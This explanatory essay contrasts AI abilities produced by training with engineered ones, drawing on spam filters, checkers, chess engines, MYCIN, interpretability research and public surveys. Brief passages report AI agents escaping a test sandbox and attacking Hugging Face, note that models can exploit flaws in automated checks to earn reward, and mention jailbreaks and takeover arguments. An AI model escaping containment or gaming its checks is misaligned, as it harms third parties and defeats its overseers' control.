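# How people understand AI capabilities that arise from training rather than design

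## What does it mean for an ability to come from training?

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT can translate, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Their makers wrote a training procedure instead of writing instructions for most of these tasks. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs calculated from them fit a body of data or earn rewards. A trained system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from weights set in this way. An engineered system is one whose parts, and the purpose of each, people specify before they build it. A capability, or ability, is a kind of task that a system can perform when someone tests it, whether or not anyone intended it.

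People often assume that somebody must have programmed each thing a trained system can do. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) calls such informal explanations "folk theories", which guide what people expect of a technology. He finds them among researchers and policymakers as well as the public. Knowing what a programmer writes and what training fills in helps show where these explanations go wrong.

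### A spam filter written two ways

Spam filtering shows the difference on a small scale. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes how he first tried writing rules. He read spam, noticed a feature and wrote code to look for it. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary mail. After six months, his rules caught most spam, but he struggled to catch the last few percent, and as he made the rules stricter, they flagged more ordinary mail.

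Graham then stopped naming features and counted words. He wrote a program that counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 ordinary ones, then uses the two counts to calculate the probability that a message containing the word is spam. Suppose a word occurs 400 times in the spam and twice in the ordinary mail. Its rate in spam is 400/4,000, or 0.1. He doubled all the counts for ordinary mail, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement, so the rate there is 4/4,000, or 0.001. The probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), about 0.99. For each new message, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, combines those probabilities, and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9.

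One of the strongest signs of spam turned out to be "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page. Graham says that counting words revealed this clue, and that the method was cleverer than he had been.

With the rules, a person specified the clue to look for, the word "click". With the filter, Graham wrote a counting procedure and some constants (the doubling, the fifteen words, the 0.9 cut-off, a default of 0.4 for unfamiliar words), several of which he found by trial and error. The code calculated the probabilities of individual words from his mail, so the same code would have produced a different filter from different mail. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for getting mail through Graham's filter, but would mean nothing in most other inboxes. His main result, fewer than 5 spams missed per 1,000 and no real mail lost, also comes from filtering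 his own mail using counts from his own mail, which is how he meant people to use the method.

### How a language model gets its weights

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is also a set of numbers fitted to text, but it has far more numbers than Graham's filter, and they are much harder to interpret. IBM's *What Does AI Look Like* (2026) depicts GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as 577 tables holding 175 billion numbers. In Graham's filter, one could look up "click" and see how much it counted. GPT-3's biggest table has a row for each word or piece of a word, but each row is 12,288 numbers long, and the other 576 tables have no such labels.

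Training starts with pretraining. Developers assemble a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights begin as random numbers. The training program takes a stretch of text and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then compares those probabilities with the actual next token, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

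The program scores each prediction with a number called the loss. As Tauber, in *MicroGPT Visualized*, sets out, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −ln(p)

Suppose a text continues "she poured the tea into the" with the word "cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If later updates raise the probability to 0.50, the loss falls to −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of "cup", and very large if it were so confident in another word that it gave "cup" a probability close to zero.

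The program uses calculus to update the model. Suppose the model has only four candidates, "cup", "pot", "mug" and "sink", and scores them all 0, so each has a probability of 0.25. For a loss of this form, the slope with respect to the score of the right word, "cup", is its probability minus one, or −0.75. The slope for each wrong word is its probability, 0.25. Subtracting each slope from its score gives "cup" a score of 0.75 and the others −0.25. This raises the probability of "cup" to about 0.48 and brings the loss to about 0.74. A real model calculates its scores from its weights, so the program can't adjust the scores directly. It works backwards through the calculation to find the slope for every weight, then adjusts all the weights at once, by much smaller amounts than in this example. It then repeats the process with the next stretch of text.

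That is nearly all of pretraining. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the procedure into one short Python file, *microgpt*, which he describes as "the complete algorithm", with everything else "just efficiency". Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026) reports what happens when the file runs. The model has 4,192 weights and works with single characters, using 27 possible tokens. Guessing uniformly among 27 tokens gives a loss of ln 27, or 3.30, which is roughly where training starts. After 1,000 updates the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.09 for the right character, up from 0.04. The model has no practical use, but large models are trained by the same loop of predicting, scoring and adjusting the weights.

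The training loop has no code for translation or arithmetic, but it can produce both because they help lower the loss. A big enough body of text contains phrasebooks, bilingual web pages and footnotes that translate French phrases into English. After "the French word for dog is", weights that make "chien" more likely have a lower loss than weights that don't. The text also contains many sums. Weights can fit some of these by storing them, and language models do store some passages word for word. But there are more possible sums than any model could store, and weights that carry out something like addition will also fit sums that were never in the data. So an ability that helps with prediction can form without anyone specifying it. Researchers have to test each ability to find out how much of it is storage and how much is general method. Lin argues that most outputs recombine patterns from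 many sources, and rejects the picture of a language model as a giant lookup table.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may write four more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers use post-training to make it more helpful. They train the model on instructions paired with good answers, or they collect human judgements about which of several answers is better and turn those judgements into a reward. They can also reward correct solutions to tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems. In that last case, developers have deliberately chosen the ability they want, but nobody has written the method the model uses to get the answer.

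Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Lin lists as one of his six misconceptions the idea that it changes only the model's manners and leaves the rest untouched. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. It refuses some political questions or gives official answers to them, partly because of filters in the official app and partly because of its weights. Outside groups trained the public weights further on uncensored answers and got versions that refused less and kept their ability to reason. The refusals in the weights were learned behaviour that more training could change.

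A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so conversations with users do not change them. If a chatbot seems to remember what someone told it last week, that is generally because the product stored a note elsewhere and inserted it into the model's input. To change the weights, the developer has to train the model again, and normally releases the result as a new version.

### What developers choose

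Developers make a great many decisions along the way:

- the data, including what to filter out and which example answers to use in post-training
- the architecture, meaning the number and shape of the tables of weights and the order of the calculations (IBM's guess is that GPT-3's tables are 12,288 columns wide because OpenAI's budget stretched no further)
- the objective, which in pretraining is a low loss on the next token
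- the rewards in post-training, and who or what judges the answers
- the amount of computing, which limits how large the model can be and how many updates it gets

Developers also build ordinary software around the model, such as filters and search tools, but they don't write the model's weights. Typing in GPT-3's weights at one per second would take about 5,500 years, and the larger problem is that nobody would know which values to type.

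Developers still have a lot of influence over what a model learns, though most of it is indirect. They can change the data or the reward, train the model, and test the result. An ability that nobody programmed may therefore still be one that somebody wanted or could have prevented.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call abilities emergent, by which they mean one of two things. One is that nobody explicitly programmed the ability. By that standard, nearly everything a language model does is emergent, including using correct grammar, and so is the tendency of Graham's spam filter to treat bright red as a sign of spam. Used this way, the word describes where an ability came from and doesn't indicate when it appeared.

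Machine-learning researchers often use "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that tests find absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This is a claim about the shape of a graph, with size along the bottom and test scores up the side, and researchers dispute how many of the reported jumps are real. (Neither usage matches that of the learning scientist Michelene Chi, for whom an emergent process is a pattern arising from many interactions with no part in control.)

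The word "emergent" can mean that an ability was not programmed or that it appeared suddenly as models grew. An unprogrammed ability can improve smoothly with every increase in size, and a skill that developers trained for on purpose might show up only above a certain size. A reader who confuses the two meanings will expect every unprogrammed ability to arrive without warning. If that reader then learns that a sudden jump was an artefact of the test, they may wrongly conclude that the ability must have been programmed.

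### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

The idea that a machine does only what someone orders it to do is much older than language models. People usually trace it to Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later versions added the word "only" to the second statement. Lovelace also allowed that the engine could reach results nobody had worked out before, if someone knew the series of operations that led to them. This was a fair description of a machine designed to run on punched cards, each standing for an operation or a place to put a number.

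Alan Turing (1950), a mathematician who helped found computer science, thought Lovelace had been reasonable on the evidence she had, but he disputed the general claim. He replied to the version that says a machine can never surprise anyone by saying that machines surprised him all the time. He thought the mistake was to assume that a person who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers by studying its earlier outputs.

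That reply covers any complicated program, including one that a person wrote line by line. Turing's discussion of learning machines goes further. He estimated that sixty people working at his own speed would need fifty years to write a program that could hold a conversation like an adult. He proposed writing a simple "child" program instead and educating it, in part with rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and that the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange" given this.

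He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if the machine follows fixed rules. He answered that learning changes more modest, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same. In a language model, training changes the weights but not the training loop.

Nine years later, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a working example, a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting board. The score was a sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the position and multiplied by a coefficient that set its importance. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and a list of 38 candidate terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. He also fixed one further term by hand, which raised the score when the program had more pieces than its opponent. He noted that if this term's sign were reversed, the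 program would learn to get better at giving its pieces away.

Samuel's program set the remaining coefficients itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead from a later position. If the two scores differed, it shifted weight towards the terms that had pointed the right way. Samuel refused to give it standard openings or other human advice about play. He could not have supplied some of what expert players seemed to know, because he had tried to define it and failed.

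Samuel claims in his abstract that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play "a better game of checkers" than the person who wrote the program. The test games he describes support a vaguer claim. After 28 games of learning, the program was approaching play that people called "better-than-average", but it still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the improved program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Outplaying its author was easier than outplaying masters, but it mattered more for Lovelace's objection.

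Samuel did not think he had refuted her. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives a passage from the journal *Science* of September 1960, in which he insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He counted anything that follows from the programmer's rules as having been put in. By that standard he had put in the coefficients too, because his update rules produced them. But he had left their sizes and signs open, and they took some time to settle. During those first 28 games, at least 20 different terms ranked first at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed.

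## How do trained systems differ from engineered ones?

Samuel's checkers program was partly engineered and partly trained. He wrote the list of terms, and training set most of the coefficients. Other programs are much closer to being fully engineered or fully trained. Comparing an engineered program with a trained one that does a similar job shows how the two approaches differ.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections. It had about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. It asked a doctor about the patient, listed the bacteria that might be responsible, gave a confidence level and reasons for each, and recommended drugs. One well-known rule goes roughly like this: if there are bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably got in through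 the gut, then there is some evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that they are *Bacteroides*.

*The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* describes how medical AI later moved from IF-THEN rules towards networks trained on images. John Zech and colleagues tested one such network in 2018. They trained it on chest X-rays labelled by whether the patient appeared to have pneumonia, and wrote no rules about what pneumonia looks like.

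Two chess programs, Deep Blue and AlphaZero, form a similar pair. People wrote the code that looks ahead in both, but the programs differ in how they judge the positions they reach. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, recognised patterns on the board and added up their values. In a 2002 paper, its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, counted about 8,000 patterns and said they had set the great majority by hand. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and random weights. It played against itself, and the training program adjusted the weights to predict the winner more accurately and to favour moves that looked good on further search. Within hours it was beating Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

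### What exists before the system does

Engineers usually have an idea of how a thing will work before they build it. Construction Physics' *The Invention Algorithm* reviews many histories of inventions and finds that inventors almost always begin with a concept of how the parts will produce the effect. For example, the physicist Charles Townes worked out the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, on an envelope while sitting on a park bench.

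MYCIN's builders started from doctors' knowledge. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering" for putting an expert's knowledge into a program. This only works for knowledge that the expert can express. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that a 1970s diagnostic tool of this kind lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. Samuel had the same trouble with checkers experts.

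People also specify trained systems, but they specify the training and the result they want. Zech's team chose the images, the labels and the shape of the network, but left open which features of an X-ray should count as signs of pneumonia. DeepMind's team set winning as AlphaZero's objective without giving it a value for a bishop, which Deep Blue's team had to supply for their system.

Engineering and training both involve search. Construction Physics describes invention as a search through a huge number of possible arrangements, most of which don't work. But an inventor who finds a working arrangement can normally say what each part is for, because a concept guided the search. Training produces a working set of weights without an explanation of what each part does.

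### Finding a fault and fixing it

A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask where it came from. *Interval Coded Scoring* notes that many expert systems could show which rules had led to a decision. If a rule was wrong, someone could rewrite it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* says that MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, had wanted a simple, uniform format that would be easy to modify.

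Even in MYCIN, a program made of readable rules, people could find the rule responsible for a conclusion without fully understanding why it was there or how it would combine with the others. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently stain the teeth. Someone deciding whether to make an exception for a dying child would have to find that reason elsewhere. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules were condensed versions of deeper knowledge about disease, and that writing this knowledge down would make the system easier to understand and change. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, MYCIN's confidence numbers added noise that limited how many steps of inference it could chain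 together.

Still, they could find it, and Deep Blue's designers could do the same. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, they added new patterns to address particular weaknesses they had seen in that match and in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

The network that Zech and his colleagues trained had a much less convenient fault. Its training X-rays came from Mount Sinai in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others, so any clue to the hospital was also a clue to the diagnosis. The images contained many such clues, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. Another network could identify the hospital system more than 99.9% of the time.

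The pneumonia network has no line of code that raises the score for images from Mount Sinai, so researchers can't remove this behaviour by deleting one. The weights that respond to such clues may also help the network detect shadows on a lung. Researchers have to change the data, for instance by balancing the number of cases from each hospital or covering up the tokens, and retrain the network. They then have to retest everything, because training can also change behaviour they had no complaint about.

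### Predicting behaviour, and what tests are for

A written program can be readable and still carry out too many steps for anyone to follow. Someone with MYCIN's rules and one patient's details could work out its conclusion with a pencil. No one could do that for Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million positions a second. Its designers could explain why it scored one position above another, but they couldn't foresee its moves in a game, which is the kind of surprise Turing had in mind.

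For a trained network, people mostly predict behaviour from earlier behaviour. They try it on a sample of cases and expect similar results on similar cases. Zech's team measured how often their network gave the higher score to the right image when it compared one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. On new images from the two hospital systems in the training data, it did so about 93% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every one from the National Institutes of Health would already have scored about 86%. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's figure fell to about 82%. Looking through the weights would not have revealed that drop in advance. (Researchers also try to forecast abilities from the size of a model, with mixed success.)

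Tests of trained systems often serve a different purpose from tests of engineered ones. An engineer testing a pump knows how much water it should move and checks that it does. A failure means that someone built it wrongly or wrote a bad specification. People who test a language model are often trying to find out what it can do. They give it chemistry questions or computers to break into, because the training objective didn't specify either ability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that trial is the only way to discover jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its developer tried to block. If a week of testing turns up no dangerous ability, that is evidence that the model has none, but a tester with a better prompt might find one the week after.

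MYCIN needed some of this kind of testing as well. Its builders regarded the 1974 version as an experiment to find out whether a collection of rules could perform like an expert, which they couldn't tell from reading the rules. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* reports that MYCIN did better than physicians in tests, but that clinics didn't adopt it because of the time needed to enter data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns. So people can also discover things by testing engineered systems. MYCIN's builders could check each rule against a specification and used experiments to learn how well the rules worked together, whereas nearly everything people learn about a trained network has to come from experiment.

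### The parts of an AI product that people do write

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, they are using a trained model inside a good deal of ordinary software. Developers write or set up:

- the system prompt, a set of instructions in plain language that goes into the model's input before the user's message
- tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a calculator or something that runs code
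- search, which fetches web pages and adds their text to the input
- filters, which block some inputs and outputs (and are often small trained models themselves)
- permissions, which determine the files, websites and accounts that the model's commands can reach

People who think a chatbot "looks things up" are sometimes right. If it gives yesterday's football score, the score almost certainly came from a search. If it multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly, it may have used a conventionally programmed calculator. The same model could give a much worse answer to the same question with its tools switched off. To explain an ability, we need to know which part of the product supplied it.

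The system prompt is hard to classify as trained or engineered, because people write every word of it but its effect still depends on the weights. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to open the payroll folder. It can set a permission, an engineered barrier that makes the operating system refuse any attempt. Or it can put "do not open the payroll folder" in the system prompt. That instruction looks like a rule in a program, but the model processes it as more text, so it works only as well as training has made the model follow such instructions.

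In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI had to change both engineered and trained parts of the system. The company thought several changes to training had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It first edited the system prompt, which took effect quickly and helped somewhat. Then it went back to the previous version of the model. It had no way to remove the flattery and keep the rest of the update.

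In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry Farrell and Shalizi write in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* that the episode has unsettled people who thought of AI models as parrots. A sandbox is ordinary software, so engineers can look for the gap and close it. But the agents' ability to find and use gaps is in their weights, so they will still have it in the next sandbox.

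Developers may have wanted a model to find bugs, or do something similar, but they may not know what method it learned. To make a model better at coding, they reward solutions that pass automatic checks. A solution that exploits a mistake in the checks earns the same reward as a correct one, so developers might not like the method if they knew it.

Developers can target other kinds of work by collecting demonstrations. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) describes the method as paying enough people to let you record them doing a task, then adding the recordings to the next training run. The essay offers this as a reason to expect that AI can learn to do anything a human does. The method lets a company choose which skill to train for, but only training and testing can show whether the system learns it.

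### "Grown, not built"

People who work on AI often say that AI systems are grown. Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Olah says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei contrasts them with ordinary software, where a video game character says a line because a person programmed it to, and a food delivery app lets customers tip because a person added that feature. When a model summarises a financial document, he says, nobody can explain precisely why it picked one word over another.

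He compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, provides water and sunlight, and puts up a trellis. These choices determine roughly where the plant will grow, but not its exact shape. An AI developer picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms form from these. The claim is fairly modest. It concerns how those mechanisms form and how little anyone knows about them, and "more than" allows for everything people do build.

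Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, describe AI as "Grown, Not Crafted", the title of the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* says that although AIs are code running on computers, they violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, highlights their comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Engineers likewise know how to run the training but can't tell from the weights how the model will behave.

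Yudkowsky and Soares use the claim that models are grown as one step in an argument that superhuman AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The later steps are that training for success produces systems with goals of their own, that these goals won't be the ones developers wanted, and that humans would lose the resulting conflict. Someone can accept that models are grown and reject any of the later steps. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't prove that such a system would be difficult to control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that makes training tasks for AI, complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. That complaint applies more strongly to the predictions than to the second chapter, since anyone can inspect how developers train models.

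*AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 1 December 2026) compares AI to domesticated plants and animals. It counts as technology anything that humans have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. People build a car from parts, and an engineer could explain why each one is there. But they got wheat, horses and dogs by shaping living things they hadn't designed.

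Selective breeding, like training, can produce an intended result without anyone designing the mechanism behind it. In the mid-twentieth century, plant breeders wanted wheat with short, stiff stalks that wouldn't fall over under a heavy load of grain. They got it by crossing plants and keeping the short ones. Geneticists didn't isolate the genes responsible until 1999. The breeders had deliberately produced short stalks, but they could not have explained how the plants made them.

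Training an AI model resembles breeding animals, but it gives developers far more control in some ways. A breeder has to wait for a new generation and choose among whatever variations appear, while a training program calculates which way to adjust every weight. Developers can also copy a model, return to last week's version, or read and change any number inside it, none of which a farmer can do with a horse. But farmers have thousands of years of experience with horses, and each generation of horses is much like the last. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and its developers may have had only a few months to look for them.

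### Objections to the phrase

Kraus makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution. No engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check progress, ran tests and made changes. AI developers can do all of this, and they have commercial and legal reasons to. This is an important correction for anyone who takes "grown" to mean "left to grow". Olah and Amodei could accept it and still say that models are grown, since gardeners also prune their plants. People still disagree about how much control these interventions give developers, and the answer probably varies by ability. Developers have been able to make models much better at coding by rewarding it, but have had much less success in making models that no one can jailbreak.

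Other critics worry that the word "grown" may suggest a living thing to people who don't know the details. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, criticize both utopian and dystopian writers for treating it as "akin to a separate species", in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes. A Romanian opinion column, Digi24's *Când inteligența crește fără biologie* ("When intelligence grows without biology"), shows how quickly the word can lead to that view. It opens with the statement that people are born, robots are built and AI is grown, and correctly explains that a programmer can point to the faulty line in a classic program. But it soon compares AI to an organism in a greenhouse and asks how humans can compete with a mind that never tires.

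Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the metaphors people use for AI misdirect public concern. Amber Sinha's main target is talk of superintelligent entities escaping human control, but the worry extends to "grown". A company whose product has done harm might like the public to think of the harm as something that sprouted. The phrase doesn't support that excuse. Someone who breeds fighting dogs hasn't designed a single muscle, and nobody thinks this clears them. AI developers likewise shape what they train, and they also decide how long to test it and whether to release it. (Courts and legislators have their own ways of dividing responsibility, which depend on more than the metaphor.)

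Farrell and Shalizi instead describe language models as compressed human culture. They compare them to the singers of epic poems, who recombined stock characters, themes and phrases in each performance rather than memorising thousands of lines. This comparison draws attention to the models' dependence on what millions of people have written, which a plant comparison leaves out. It explains less about how the compression works inside the model, which is what Olah wanted to describe. It also fits AlphaZero badly, since AlphaZero learned chess without any human games.

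Another objection is that engineered systems surprise their makers too. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case for this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Misled about how much water was in the system, they cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers had specified the valve, the light and the pumps, and each failure was small on its own. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. He called them "normal" because they come from the structure of the system.

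Perrow's argument shows that specifying every part of a system doesn't make the whole predictable, so predictability doesn't cleanly separate engineered systems from trained ones. But investigators were able to reconstruct what happened at Three Mile Island, down to the indicator light, and engineers could then fit plants with indicators that show the valve's actual position. When a language model does something strange, there is often no comparable part to find. And since companies now put these models inside products with many tools and permissions, those products can combine unpredictable interactions with failures that are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, also accept that it can be unpredictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section titled "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

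### What researchers can trace inside a model

How much a trained model differs from an engineered one depends partly on how well people can analyze its parts after training. Olah has long thought that people should study networks the way natural scientists study nature, and *Zoom In*, which he and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, made specific claims about networks that others could test.

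In Amodei's account of the work up to 2025, the earliest successes came from networks that classify images. Researchers found a unit that responds to cars and draws on units that respond to wheels. In language models, most units respond to a mix of unrelated things. A model can represent more concepts than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units, which researchers call superposition. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can separate some of these combinations into "features", each of which responds to something a person can recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3% at most.

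Researchers can also change a feature to see what happens. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This comes close to adjusting a single part of a language model the way Deep Blue's designers adjusted the value of a pattern.

Researchers next traced how features affect each other. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". So the model isn't simply retrieving a stored answer to that question. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out the last digit. Together they give 95. Asked how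 it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nobody had programmed the two-path method, and the model's explanation would not have revealed it.

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also traces a simplified substitute for the model, so its findings are hypotheses that need checking against the real one. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of these circuits by hand and that he expected there to be millions. By then, interpretability tools had already had some practical use. One team at Anthropic deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some with help from these tools. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

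Others were less hopeful. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?*, by the investment firm SignalFire, cites a press report that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere are still struggling to map even small parts of their models. One team leader at DeepMind had become disillusioned with a popular technique after working intensively on it for a year. SignalFire contrasts these researchers with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people do basically understand language models, because the models approximately "regurgitate" their training data. The two sides are partly talking about different things. LeCun is describing where the outputs come from, and even if he is right, knowing that doesn't let anyone identify which weights to change to correct a particular mistake.

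Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried a less ambitious approach. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) relays the story from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. In 2018 Kim showed that popular methods for interpreting networks didn't explain how the networks worked. She later gave up on describing a whole network and tried to teach people some of what it had learned. She picked out several concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human players, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed chess grandmasters positions where they applied. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the idea behind the moves. Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers are expected to explain their methods to colleagues as well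 as solve problems.

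## What does the public believe about where AI's abilities come from?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but far fewer can identify how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and made the data public. Punya Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% knew that chatbots "write and answer questions with text". The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write and what the systems are doing when they respond to someone.

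| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
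| | Passing on an answer that a human writes | 6% |

On the first question, 56% chose an answer in which people supplied either the rules or the replies. On the second, 66% chose one in which the system fetches a reply that already exists.

People can make one of these mistakes without the other. More people got the first question right than the second, so at least 11% of the sample knew that AI learns from text but did not choose word prediction. Perhaps they thought the system stored the books it was trained on.

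College graduates and frequent users were more likely to know that AI learns from text. Gen Z answered correctly most often, while older people tended to answer that AI follows rules written by programmers, which is how most software worked when they first used computers. Mishra reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

Regular users did no better on the second question, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. A person could use a chatbot every day without seeing anything that rules out the database. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the chatbot answers "Canberra", the reply looks the same whether the system looked it up or predicted it.

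### Problems with the questions

The four shares for the second question add up to 100%, so no one was recorded as "don't know", even though 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that people chose "not sure" 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it. Some of Searchlight's respondents probably had no view until the pollsters gave them a list of answers.

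Guessing can't explain most of the 45% who chose the database. If people with no idea had chosen evenly among the four answers, a quarter of them would have picked the human writer. Only 6% of the sample did, so at most about 24% could have been guessing this way, and they would have added only 6 points to the database's share. The others who chose the database had some reason to prefer it, though it may have been only that the word was familiar.

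Researchers can reduce this problem by screening out people who know nothing about the subject. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US and skipped some questions for the 163 who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Researchers can also ask an open question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, while only 3% named search engines. This suggests that few people think of AI as search without being prompted, although someone who answered "ChatGPT" could still believe that it works by searching.

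Wording also affects survey results, because many people evidently know that AI can make things up but don't know the word "hallucinate" for it. When Searchlight's pollsters asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", about half (51%) knew, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, which is probably too pessimistic. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only about 40% said they knew what people mean by AI hallucinating, but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up.

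YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for (large language model), ranging from 60% of Gen Z to 18% of baby boomers. Among daily AI users, 41% could. People can know what the abbreviation stands for without knowing how a model gets its abilities.

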